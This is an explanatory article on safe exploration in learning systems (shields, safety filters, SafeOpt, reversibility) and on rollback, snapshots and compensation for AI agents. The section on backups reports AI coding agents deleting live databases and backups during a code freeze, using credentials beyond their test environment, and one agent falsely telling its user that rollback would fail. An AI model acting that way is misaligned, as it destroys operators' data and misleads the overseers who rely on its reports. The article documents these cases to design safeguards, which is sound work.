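Protection can speed up learning because the learner spends less time on disasters. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They used a predictive filter to correct its actions, penalised it when corrections were needed, and started it from safe positions. The fastest-learning version reached 80% of its final score in about a seventh of the training steps that the fastest unfiltered learner needed. Each step took roughly five times as long to compute, but this is worthwhile if the steps happen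 on a real machine.

The filtered drones broke their limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with at least 67% for the unfiltered ones. The unfiltered rate is so high partly because the figure of eight itself extended beyond the permitted area. The filtered drones still broke their limits because the filter was designed to exceed them slightly, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution. This made training more efficient, but the limits were no longer hard. A designer could make the same choice on real hardware only by setting the limits well short of the point where damage begins.

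### Learners that depend on the shield

If a shield always turns acceleration near a wall into coasting, the learner has no reason to stop accelerating. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that when the learner receives the ordinary reward for a corrected action, its final policy may well contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Punishing the learner instead does not guarantee that it will unlearn every unsafe action.

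Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the dependence by removing the filter after training. The highest possible score was 250.

| Weight of the penalty for corrections | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The learners with the two lighter penalties could barely fly without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and kept the score within 2% of the best, although results without the filter varied widely. But every learner, including those with the heaviest penalty, broke the limits once the filter was off. A good score without the filter therefore doesn't show that the policy is safe without it.

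*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested a more gradual transition, in which the probability that the shield acted fell from 1 to 0. Performance stayed close to that of learners that kept the shield. This could help where the shield is too slow or needs too much computation for everyday use, but the safety guarantee ends as soon as the shield begins to skip steps.

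Penalties can also do harm. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the penalised learners settled on a longer path than necessary. Heavy penalties badly worsened the performance of some of Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum controllers. If the shield will stay on, the designer can choose the penalty based on performance alone.

### Too many variables

The elimination procedure has to consider every combination of values of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 states. The drone has 12 variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, which give $10^{24}$ states. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about six continuous variables. Krasowski and colleagues cite a limit of four for a closely related method.

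One way around this is to leave out from the model whatever doesn't affect safety. The only input to the shield for Alshiekh and colleagues' car was whether a wall lay within 60 pixels and on which side, and the shield took two seconds to compute. A simplified model is sound only if it includes everything the full system might do, so it has to treat some harmless states as dangerous.

Oh and colleagues tested another approach on a simulated wheeled robot with more than 40 observed quantities. They trained a fallback policy for emergencies and a neural network to estimate which states were safe. A filter that relied on the network's estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than the unprotected learners had. A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot stopped safely in that simulation. This filter had no violations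 in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final scores matched or exceeded those of the unprotected learners.

This second filter resembles proof-carrying code, where an unreliable tool may search for a proof because a simple checker checks it. A bad fallback policy isn't dangerous, since it only makes the filter refuse more actions. But the check depends on predicting where the robot will go, which is much easier in a simulation than on a road.

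### Errors in the model

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a shield built for 5 m/s² still lets it coast, and the car then hits the wall at 6.7 m/s despite full braking. Similarly, if a faulty sensor overstates the distance by one metre on a dry road, the shield lets the car coast and it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore point out that the perception system needs verification too.

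The guarantee in Alshiekh and colleagues' method holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Their game counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the controller, so the shield may stop protecting anything once such behaviour occurs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimization that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This helps a system that has left the safe set but not yet suffered damage.

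The more basic remedy is to include in $T(s,a)$ every outcome that the designer can't rule out. If the car's brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the shield has to assume 4. The car then needs 28.1 metres to stop, so at 30 metres it may no longer coast and has to brake immediately at about 3 m/s². Moving obstacles make this worse, because hardly any state is safe if other drivers may do anything. Designers often settle for guaranteeing only that the car will not cause a crash, even if it can't avoid every crash that others cause.

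Choosing the range of outcomes a filter should allow for is difficult on real equipment. Before flying their policies on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far its movements differed from the model's predictions. Because the data contained many outliers, they set the filter's allowance at the average error plus three standard deviations, which was about 40% of the largest error they had seen. The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover some of the errors the drone had already produced. The filtered policies scored up to 20% higher than one trained with neither a filter nor penalties.

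A designer who allows for every conceivable error may end up with a safe set too small to be useful. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) say in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that safety filters based on hand-designed constraints usually have this problem. Starting with no model doesn't work either, because the designer could then find out which actions are dangerous only by trying them.

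## Enlarging a safe region when the system's behaviour is unknown

If a Mars rover can judge unsurveyed ground only by driving onto it, its first bad guess may tip it over. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls safe search without any assumptions "hopeless".

To enlarge a safe region, the search must start with a point known to be safe and an assumption that similar choices have similar effects, so that a measurement at one point limits what can be true nearby. The starting point is often easy to supply, since most machines have some setting at which they already run without trouble. The similarity assumption is harder to justify but necessary. Yang and colleagues prove that a safe region can't grow unless data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside, which is possible only if the system has some kind of continuity.

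### Certifying one neighbour at a time

Suppose a machine has one dial. At setting $s$ it has a safety margin $f(s)$, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. The designer doesn't know $f$, but does know that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit the dial turns. The sensor is noisy, so a measurement at setting $s'$ gives only an interval that probably contains $f(s')$. If $l(s')$ is the lower end of that interval, then for any other setting $s$

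$$f(s) \;\ge\; f(s') - L\,|s-s'| \;\ge\; l(s') - L\,|s-s'|.$$

The first step uses the maximum rate of change and the second uses the lower bound. If the last expression is at least $h$, then $s$ must be safe. Sui and colleagues built their algorithm, SafeOpt, on this rule. It certifies a new setting $s$ when some setting $s'$ that it has already certified satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,|s-s'| \ge h.$$

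With $l = 1$, $L = 2$ and $h = 0$, the rule certifies every point within 0.5 units of $s'$. The search can then measure at the new edge and apply the rule again.

Suppose the true margin is $1 - s$, so that settings above 1 are dangerous. With a perfect sensor, a measurement at 0 certifies settings up to 0.5. The margin at 0.5 is 0.5, so a measurement there extends the certified range to 0.75, and the next extends it to 0.875. Each measurement covers half the remaining distance to 1, so the search never tries a dangerous setting. If the lower bound always lies 0.1 below the true margin, the search stops at 0.9 because it can't certify the settings between 0.9 and 1, even though they are safe.

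SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at every setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and larger far from them. In each round, SafeOpt looks at the certified settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the certified region. From these two groups, it tries the setting with the widest confidence interval. The second group matters because SafeOpt may have to test poor settings before it can certify better ones. In simulations, a version that always tried the setting with the highest potential score sometimes got stuck, because it left low-scoring settings at the edge of the certified region untested.

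Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recordings of muscle activity triggered by electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. Bad electrode settings are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the region it could safely reach, while an ordinary optimizer soon crossed the safety threshold. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had fitted the smoothness of their model to 351 recorded stimulations, which somebody starting a new treatment would not have.

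Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, used a version of the method to tune SwissFEL, a free-electron laser, and HIPA, a high-intensity proton accelerator, both at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Most standard optimizers ignore warning signs such as beam losses and may change a setting too much at once, so this version also limits the size of each step. It tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints, with results they call promising. Having this many constraints makes the search more cautious. If each constraint has its own lower bound, the simplest way to keep the total risk of a wrong bound to 5% is to allow each bound a risk of about 0.02%, which widens every interval and slows the expansion.

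### Safe places with no way back

SafeOpt assumes that the search can try any certified setting next. A rover has to drive to the next place and may not be able to drive back. In this small grid, a ledge separates A2 from B2, and the rover can drive down it but not back up.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Start | Safe | Safe |
| **B** | Too steep | Safe | Not yet certified |
| **C** | Too steep | Too steep | Too steep |

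B2 is flat, so the expansion rule may certify it, and the rover can get there from A2 in one move. But it can't climb back to A2. B1 and C2 are too steep, and B3 might be too. If B3 is too steep, the rover would be stuck in B2 for the rest of its mission, undamaged but unable to continue the search. B2 is still in the safe set by the previous section's definition, since the rover can avoid damage forever by standing still.

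*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore permits a cell only if it meets three conditions. The expansion rule must certify the cell, the rover must be able to reach it in one move from a permitted cell, and the rover must be able to return to the permitted cells through certified ones, possibly over several moves. Suppose a ramp connects B3 with A3. Once measurements from row A certify B3, the rover has a way out of B2, and the algorithm permits both cells. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck, provided that the rover always moves exactly as commanded.

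*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had earlier defined safety as the ability to return. For example, a careful skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift, and a novice with a model helicopter stays low enough to land it safely just by switching it off. An exploration plan is safe if, whenever somebody ends the experiment, the system can still return to where it started with at least a chosen probability. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the search to plans that keep the environment reversible in this sense, rather than assuming that it is ergodic.

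They show that several simpler definitions fail. A list of permitted steps isn't enough, because a step may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. It isn't enough for a way home to exist either. Suppose there are two equally likely maps, the way home is through the left door on one and the right door on the other, and the wrong door is a trap. A way home exists on both maps, but a robot that doesn't know which map is correct has only a 50% chance of getting home.

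Averaging the maps can also mislead. Suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. On the averaged map, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so ten pushes would open it 99.9% of the time. In reality, the chance is still 50% after ten pushes, because if the first push fails, the other nine fail too.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore look for a single return plan that works with the chosen probability across all the possible maps. Deciding whether a safe plan of this kind exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it rejects some safe plans. With this condition they explored simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

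The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements near each cell. A new measurement then changes only a few running totals, however many came before. The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the expansion rule and the reach and return conditions.

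The averaging makes CoLSafe-MDP more cautious, because nearby cells may differ from the cell in question. With the settings for a 400-cell test grid, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. CoLSafe-MDP therefore takes more steps to expand its region, but each step takes far less computation.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with an older Gaussian-process method in a simulation based on real Martian terrain, where the steepest permitted slope was 29 degrees. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing to explore, compared with 10.73 for the older method. It never exceeded the slope limit, while the older method did so once. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states and the older method 674, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells.

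### Limits on average cost

These methods need a grid or a handful of settings. For robots with many continuous variables, researchers often use a weaker notion of safety, the constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy's expected total cost over an episode must stay within a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

A limit on expected cost per episode still permits individual disasters. Suppose the limit is 1 and destroying the robot has a cost of 100. A policy that destroys the robot in 1% of episodes has an expected cost of 1, which is within the limit, but the robot's chance of surviving 300 episodes is about 5%.

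Two recent methods for real robots assume in their analysis that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can satisfy this assumption when the budget is zero.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that somebody has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far in the episode. To this it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and 4 already spent, an action with an estimated further cost of 5 goes ahead, but one with an estimate of 7 doesn't. (This leaves out the discount that SOOPER applies to later costs.)

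SOOPER trains its new policy in a model learned from the robot's data. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner gets the reward that the cautious policy could expect from there. This favours behaviour that collects more reward without triggering a takeover. As the model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and takeovers become rarer. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the policy stays within the budget in every episode.

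SOOPER was tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Across five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test each policy against many possible models of the robot. They draw $M$ models at random from those that fit their prior knowledge, and the policy has to meet a slightly reduced budget in every one. If at least one of the models is close to the truth, the policy also meets the full budget on the real robot. When each random model has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the chance that at least one is close enough is

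$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

For $p = 1\%$, it takes 299 models to make this chance 95%. But $p$ shrinks exponentially as the number of state variables grows. If each of six variables has a 10% chance of being close enough, $p$ is one in a million and the method needs about 3 million models. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply with so few.

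Both race-car experiments used small groups of neural networks in place of the models in the proofs. Vignola and colleagues limited the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions. In their three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the networks' average estimate lost more energy. Any limit above zero allows the car to hit a tyre, which is acceptable for a small car but not for a full-size one near pedestrians.

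Both methods also assume that somebody returns the car to a starting position after each episode, which not every system allows. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, point out that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Their method permits a trial only if it will probably end in a state from which the system can be reset.

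### What "safe with probability 1 − δ" leaves out

SafeOpt's guarantee covers the whole search. With $\delta = 5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that no trial crosses the threshold, however many trials there are. Other guarantees apply to each trial separately. Brogat-Motte and colleagues require a trial to be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at any given moment, so the risk still adds up over a long search.

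A guarantee for the whole search needs very wide intervals. In SafeOpt's proof, the interval extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side of the prediction at trial $t$, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ limits how complicated $f$ can be, and $\gamma_t$ is how much $t$ measurements could reveal about it. At trial 100 with $\delta = 5\%$, the cubed logarithm is about 439. Even if $B$ were 0 and $\gamma_t$ only 1, the interval would extend more than 360 standard deviations each way, and the search would hardly expand. Researchers therefore tend to use much narrower intervals than the proof requires, so $\delta$ no longer describes the real risk. In the Mars comparison, Murali and colleagues fixed the corresponding parameter of the older method at 4.1, and that method broke the limit once.

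#### Wrong smoothness assumptions

The figure $\delta$ accounts only for unlucky measurements, because the proof takes the smoothness assumption as true. If the dial machine's margin can fall by 4 per unit instead of 2, the setting the rule certified at 0.5 may have a margin of −1. A designer who is 90% sure of $L$ and chooses $\delta = 5\%$ can therefore count on only about an 86% chance of safety (0.9 × 0.95). The smoothness assumption also suits dials and terrain much better than programs or circuits, where changing a single bit can change the behaviour completely.

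Some versions of SafeOpt don't use $L$ to certify settings, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes one that tunes a small drone's controller and certifies settings from the Gaussian process's intervals alone. But the Gaussian process relies on its own smoothness assumption, which the designer still has to get right.

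A large value for $L$ keeps the search safe but can stop it almost at once. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with their own method, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. The method finds the largest region that is safe whichever of those states occurs, explores it, and deletes possibilities that the data rule out. For example, if an action leads to position 3 and $L$ is 2, the same action taken one unit away must lead somewhere between 1 and 5. The method repeats these steps until neither the region nor the list changes, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

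They tried several values of $L$ on a simulated object that moves along a line, where the true value was 1.73.

| Assumed $L$ | Rounds until the search stopped | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% added two rounds, but one of 16% left almost the whole zone unexplored. The starting region mattered just as much. When the search began with exact knowledge of the states within 2 units of rest, it found the whole zone, but with only 1 unit it found 0.44%. On a simulated pendulum, the search found about 52% of the true zone with the standard settings.

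Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of $L$ and lowering it until the search finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true value. On a real machine this is risky, because the designer may not notice that $L$ has become too low until something breaks. Data from the safe region can help estimate $L$, but they show only the steepest change inside that region, and there may be a steeper one just outside it.

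#### Changing systems

SafeOpt, Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm and CoLSafe-MDP never withdraw a certificate. They intersect each new interval estimate with all earlier ones, so a lower bound can rise but never fall. This is correct if the system stays the same, but machines wear out. If a setting has a margin of 0.5 and wear reduces it by 0.001 per trial, the setting becomes dangerous after 500 trials but remains certified.

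A designer who can limit the rate of wear to $D$ per trial could add it to the rule:

$$l(s') - L\,|s-s'| - D\,\tau \ge h,$$

where $\tau$ is the number of trials since the measurement at $s'$. With $l = 1$, $h = 0$ and $D = 0.001$, even the certificate for $s'$ itself expires after 1,000 trials unless the search measures it again. This handles gradual wear but not a part that suddenly snaps.

#### Regions that no certified path reaches

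Suppose the dial is safe from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5, and the best setting is 4. A search that starts at 1 will never try 4, because measurements below 2 can't show that any setting beyond the dangerous gap is safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as the best point in the largest safe region the search can reach from its start, rather than the best point overall. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal reward has the same limit, since it covers only policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

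A safe gap can also stop the search. If the search can test the dial only in steps of 0.1, then with $L = 2$ and $h = 0$ it needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 to take the next step, so it can't cross a stretch where the margin is 0.15, even though that stretch is safe. Finer steps help until sensor noise becomes the limit. To get past a real gap, somebody has to show by other means that a setting on the far side is safe, then start a second search there.

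## Undoing what a candidate did

Shields and certified regions keep candidates away from damage. If the operators can restore the earlier state, a candidate may do the damage first. Suppose it deletes every file on its machine, and the operators then put back a copy they made before the trial. If the trial includes the restoration, it starts and ends in the same state $s$, so

$$T(s,c) = \{s\} \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

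Restoring a saved copy of the machine's state after each trial makes the substrate harmless even if nobody knows which candidates are dangerous. But the copy has to be complete and out of the candidate's reach, and restoring it doesn't undo effects that have already left the machine.

Suppose a customer of a bicycle shop wants a wheel that is out of stock. The shop's AI agent edits the stock list, which is a file, and adds an order to the shop's database. It then pays a supplier €200 and emails the customer that the wheel will arrive on Friday. The owner later notices that the agent ordered the wrong size. The owner can restore the file and the database exactly. The supplier may refund the money, perhaps less a fee, but the owner can't undo the email because the customer has already read it.

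### Copy-on-write snapshots

Copying a whole machine before every trial is slow and mostly unnecessary. Measurements by Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, show how little an AI agent changes at each step while it repairs software: on average about 12% of its program's memory and 0.005% of its files. A copy-on-write snapshot therefore copies only what changes. For files, it works like this:

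1. Before the trial, the system makes all existing files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top of them. It copies nothing.
2. When the candidate opens the stock list, the system looks in the top layer first, then in the layers below, where it finds the original.
3. When the candidate edits the list, the system writes the changed part to the top layer. The candidate now sees the new version, but the original is still underneath.
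4. When the candidate deletes a file, the system only notes in the top layer that the file is gone.
5. To undo the trial, the system discards the top layer. To keep the changes, it freezes that layer and adds a new empty one for the next trial.

DeltaBox, an experimental sandbox, copies file data in 4-kilobyte blocks, so a small edit to a large file requires little copying. Going back ten steps takes as long as going back one because DeltaBox only switches to an earlier list of layers.

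DeltaBox handles memory in a similar way. At each checkpoint, it makes a frozen duplicate of the running program. The two share memory until one changes part of it, and the system then copies that part. To go back, DeltaBox starts a new process from the frozen duplicate. It has to restore files and memory together, or the program's memory would reflect edits that no longer exist on disk.

Dong and colleagues compared several methods on searches in which an agent tried different repairs and often backtracked. The last column shows how long 250,000 restorations, one for each of Thompson's candidates, would take.

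| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | 250,000 restorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and rerun all earlier commands | 313 ms | 14.2 s | 41 days |
| CubeSandbox (snapshots of a whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms | 45 hours |
| E2B (snapshots of a whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 29 hours |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 1.9 ms | 8 minutes |

DeltaBox also saves while the agent is waiting for its language model, so saving causes no delay. But it is fast partly because it restores less. Many branches of a search share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox doesn't restore that machine's kernel or any files outside the task's folder. If a candidate changes those, the change carries over to later candidates. A designer who can't rule this out should restore the whole virtual machine, even though that is slower.

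The search still needs each candidate's score after the rollback, so the system has to store scores outside the part it restores.

### Backups that the candidate can't reach

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the agent also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among those a rollback reverses.

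A working backup existed, but at first Lemkin had only the agent's word on whether it would work. Operators should test their backups before the search begins, by deleting a test database and restoring it, and repeat the test from time to time because backups can stop working. Replit responded by improving its rollback system and separating development databases from live ones, which lets an agent make its mistakes on a copy.

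The candidate must also be unable to delete the backups. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of a startup called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the founder's explanation that the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and a single command could erase both without confirmation. The agent also had access to credentials that worked well beyond the test environment it was meant to use.

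Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway eventually restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The delay gives operators two days to reverse a deletion, provided the candidate can't shorten it. It is safest to keep backups under a separate account for which the candidate has no credentials.

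### All effects or none

Restoring a snapshot of the shop's whole database would remove the agent's mistaken order, but also every order other customers had placed since the snapshot. Databases avoid this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The agent's transaction might add the order and enter its cost in the accounts. Other users normally don't see these changes until the database commits them, and rolling them back doesn't affect anyone else's work. If the computer crashes halfway through, the database removes the partial changes when it restarts.

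A system that can undo a candidate's changes still needs a rule for when to commit them. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies transactions to an agent's commands and uses a simple rule. A filter lets read-only commands through and blocks a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, the system copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command ends with an error. In Yan's tests, the system blocked all 20 forbidden commands and rolled back all 20 failures.

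Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds with this protection and 4.69 without. Yan reports the extra 1.82 seconds as a 14.5% overhead, but it is 39% of the unprotected time. Most of the extra time was spent copying the whole 250-megabyte folder, which copy-on-write would avoid.

The decision rule is a bigger problem, because Yan's system keeps the result of any command that finishes without an error, even one that replaces the shop's stock list with nonsense. A search should instead restore the earlier state after every trial, unless a separate check has accepted the result.

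Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use a better rule, which looks at what the commands did. STRATUS is a team of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. It measures how bad a state $s$ is with a severity score,

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service agreements and $L$ the loss of capacity from unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each counts. An attempted repair may contain up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the result if the score is no higher than before the attempt, and otherwise undoes all of it. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. By induction, no sequence of completed attempts can leave the system worse than it was at the start.

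To undo an agent's commands, STRATUS records the earlier state of whatever each command changes and reverses the changes from newest to oldest. Only one agent at a time may change anything, so an undo can't erase another agent's work. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume.

Undoing failed attempts also made the search more successful. STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It solved two when it made only one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry without undoing the last attempt, because failed repairs tended to make the system harder to fix. The difference is large, though 13 problems is a small sample.

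The proof behind the guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for an application's own data and for dealings with outside systems. The guarantee also covers only the states between attempts. Another repair in the paper takes the severity from 12 up to 18 and then down to 9, which counts as a success even though customers experience the 18 in between. Finally, the score misses any damage it doesn't measure, so STRATUS could keep a change that corrupted old records without setting off an alert.

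### Compensating actions

Once the shop has paid for the wheel, the money is in the supplier's account, and restoring a snapshot of the shop's computers can't bring it back. The shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. For a task with several steps, the designer pairs each action with its compensation, an arrangement computer scientists call a saga.

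*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a version for AI agents that logs each action and, if the task fails, compensates for the actions in reverse order. The order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent opened an account with the supplier and then paid through it, closing the account first might leave no account to receive the refund.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It carries out actions that a language model proposes and lets a person judge the results afterwards, which is often easier than judging the code beforehand. For files, it can keep old versions with Git, a standard tool for tracking changes. For databases, it can hold a transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees the undo but may keep other users waiting, or it can commit at once and have the model write a reverse operation,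 which it first tests on a small mock database.

For web services such as Slack, GoEx looks up the reverse action in a table. If the table has no entry for an action, the model writes the entry, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Even one mistake can destroy something irreplaceable, so a harmless substrate needs their stricter option, in which developers fill in the table beforehand and the model may use only actions listed in it.

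When an action can't be undone, GoEx relies on limiting access, which the paper calls damage confinement. For example, an assistant might have permission to read emails but not to send them. GoEx also looks for the name of a service in the user's request and gives the model only the credentials for that service, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give it access to the user's bank.

Compensation is weaker than rollback because it leaves traces and can fail. It can also be expensive. If the supplier charges €10 per refund, for example, a search with 250,000 trials would cost the shop €2.5 million. Refunds may also have a deadline. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the standard labels for agents' tools can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but don't directly state which action would reverse the tool's effects, what that would cost or how long it stays possible. The designer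 has to find this out for each tool before a candidate may use it.

### The commit point

An effect passes its *commit point* when it leaves the part of the system that can be rolled back. For the shop's email, this happens when the shop's mail server hands the message to the customer's mail server. For a file deletion under Railway's new policy, it happens 48 hours after the delete command.

Engineers have long faced this problem in distributed systems, where programs on several computers recover from crashes by returning to an earlier state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, from 2002, defines the "outside world" as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back, such as printers. If a program prints an invoice, crashes and returns to a state before the printing, the printed invoice still exists. Because of this output-commit problem, the system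 must hold back any output until it is certain that it will never roll back past the state that produced it.

After a crash, the program only has to get back to where it was, so the system can release output as soon as it has saved enough information to do that. A search rolls back on purpose, to get rid of bad candidates, so it has to hold output until somebody or something accepts the run, which may take hours. *Cordon* (2026) applies this to AI agents, holding all external effects until the run passes its checks and discarding them if it fails. If the bicycle shop used such a system, the owner could spot the wrong wheel size before the customer heard anything.

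Holding output doesn't work when a candidate needs a reply. If the agent has to ask the supplier whether the wheel is available, holding the question stops the run. The designer can supply a simulated answer, end the trial there, or send the question and treat it as permanent, since the supplier learns from it what the shop wants to buy.

Nobody can withdraw information that somebody has already read. The shop can at least replace a leaked password, but it can't replace a customer's home address, so candidates that can send anything out unchecked must not have access to data that can't be replaced.

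Accepting a run brings its own difficulties, because no single transaction covers the shop's file, database, supplier and customer. A sensible order leaves the effects that are hardest to undo until last:

1. The system makes the edited stock list the current version and commits the database transaction. Besides the order, this transaction stores the payment and the email as entries in a list of things to send.
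2. A separate program works through the list and pays the supplier.
3. When the payment has succeeded, the program sends the email.

If the payment fails, the shop can cancel the order, and the customer hasn't yet heard about Friday. If the computer crashes after the first step, the list is still in the database and the program can continue from there.

The confirmation may also get lost after the payment goes through, so the program can't tell whether it has paid. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on two small language models in this situation, on 12 business tasks. Agents that tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, there were no duplicates on the three tasks whose services supported them, but the overall rate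 fell only to 45% because half of the tasks used services with no protection against duplicates.

Rolling back can cause the same mistake. Suppose the agent pays the supplier during the run, and the operators then restore its memory from before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid and may pay again. The log of external effects therefore has to be kept outside the snapshot, as the scores are.

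These methods are well established in databases but not yet in AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Robots that learn to reset themselves

Nobody can restore a robot's physical state from a snapshot, so after each trial the robot has to return to its starting position or somebody has to put it there. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other learns to bring the robot back.

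The second policy also has a veto. For each proposed action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the robot will get back. The action goes ahead only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If an action would leave the robot's estimated chance of returning below a threshold, $Q_{\min}$, the attempt ends and the reset policy takes over. With $Q_{\min} = 0.4$, for example, the robot may not take an action that leaves it a 30% chance of returning. This is a learned version of the rule that a Mars rover may enter only cells it can return from. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

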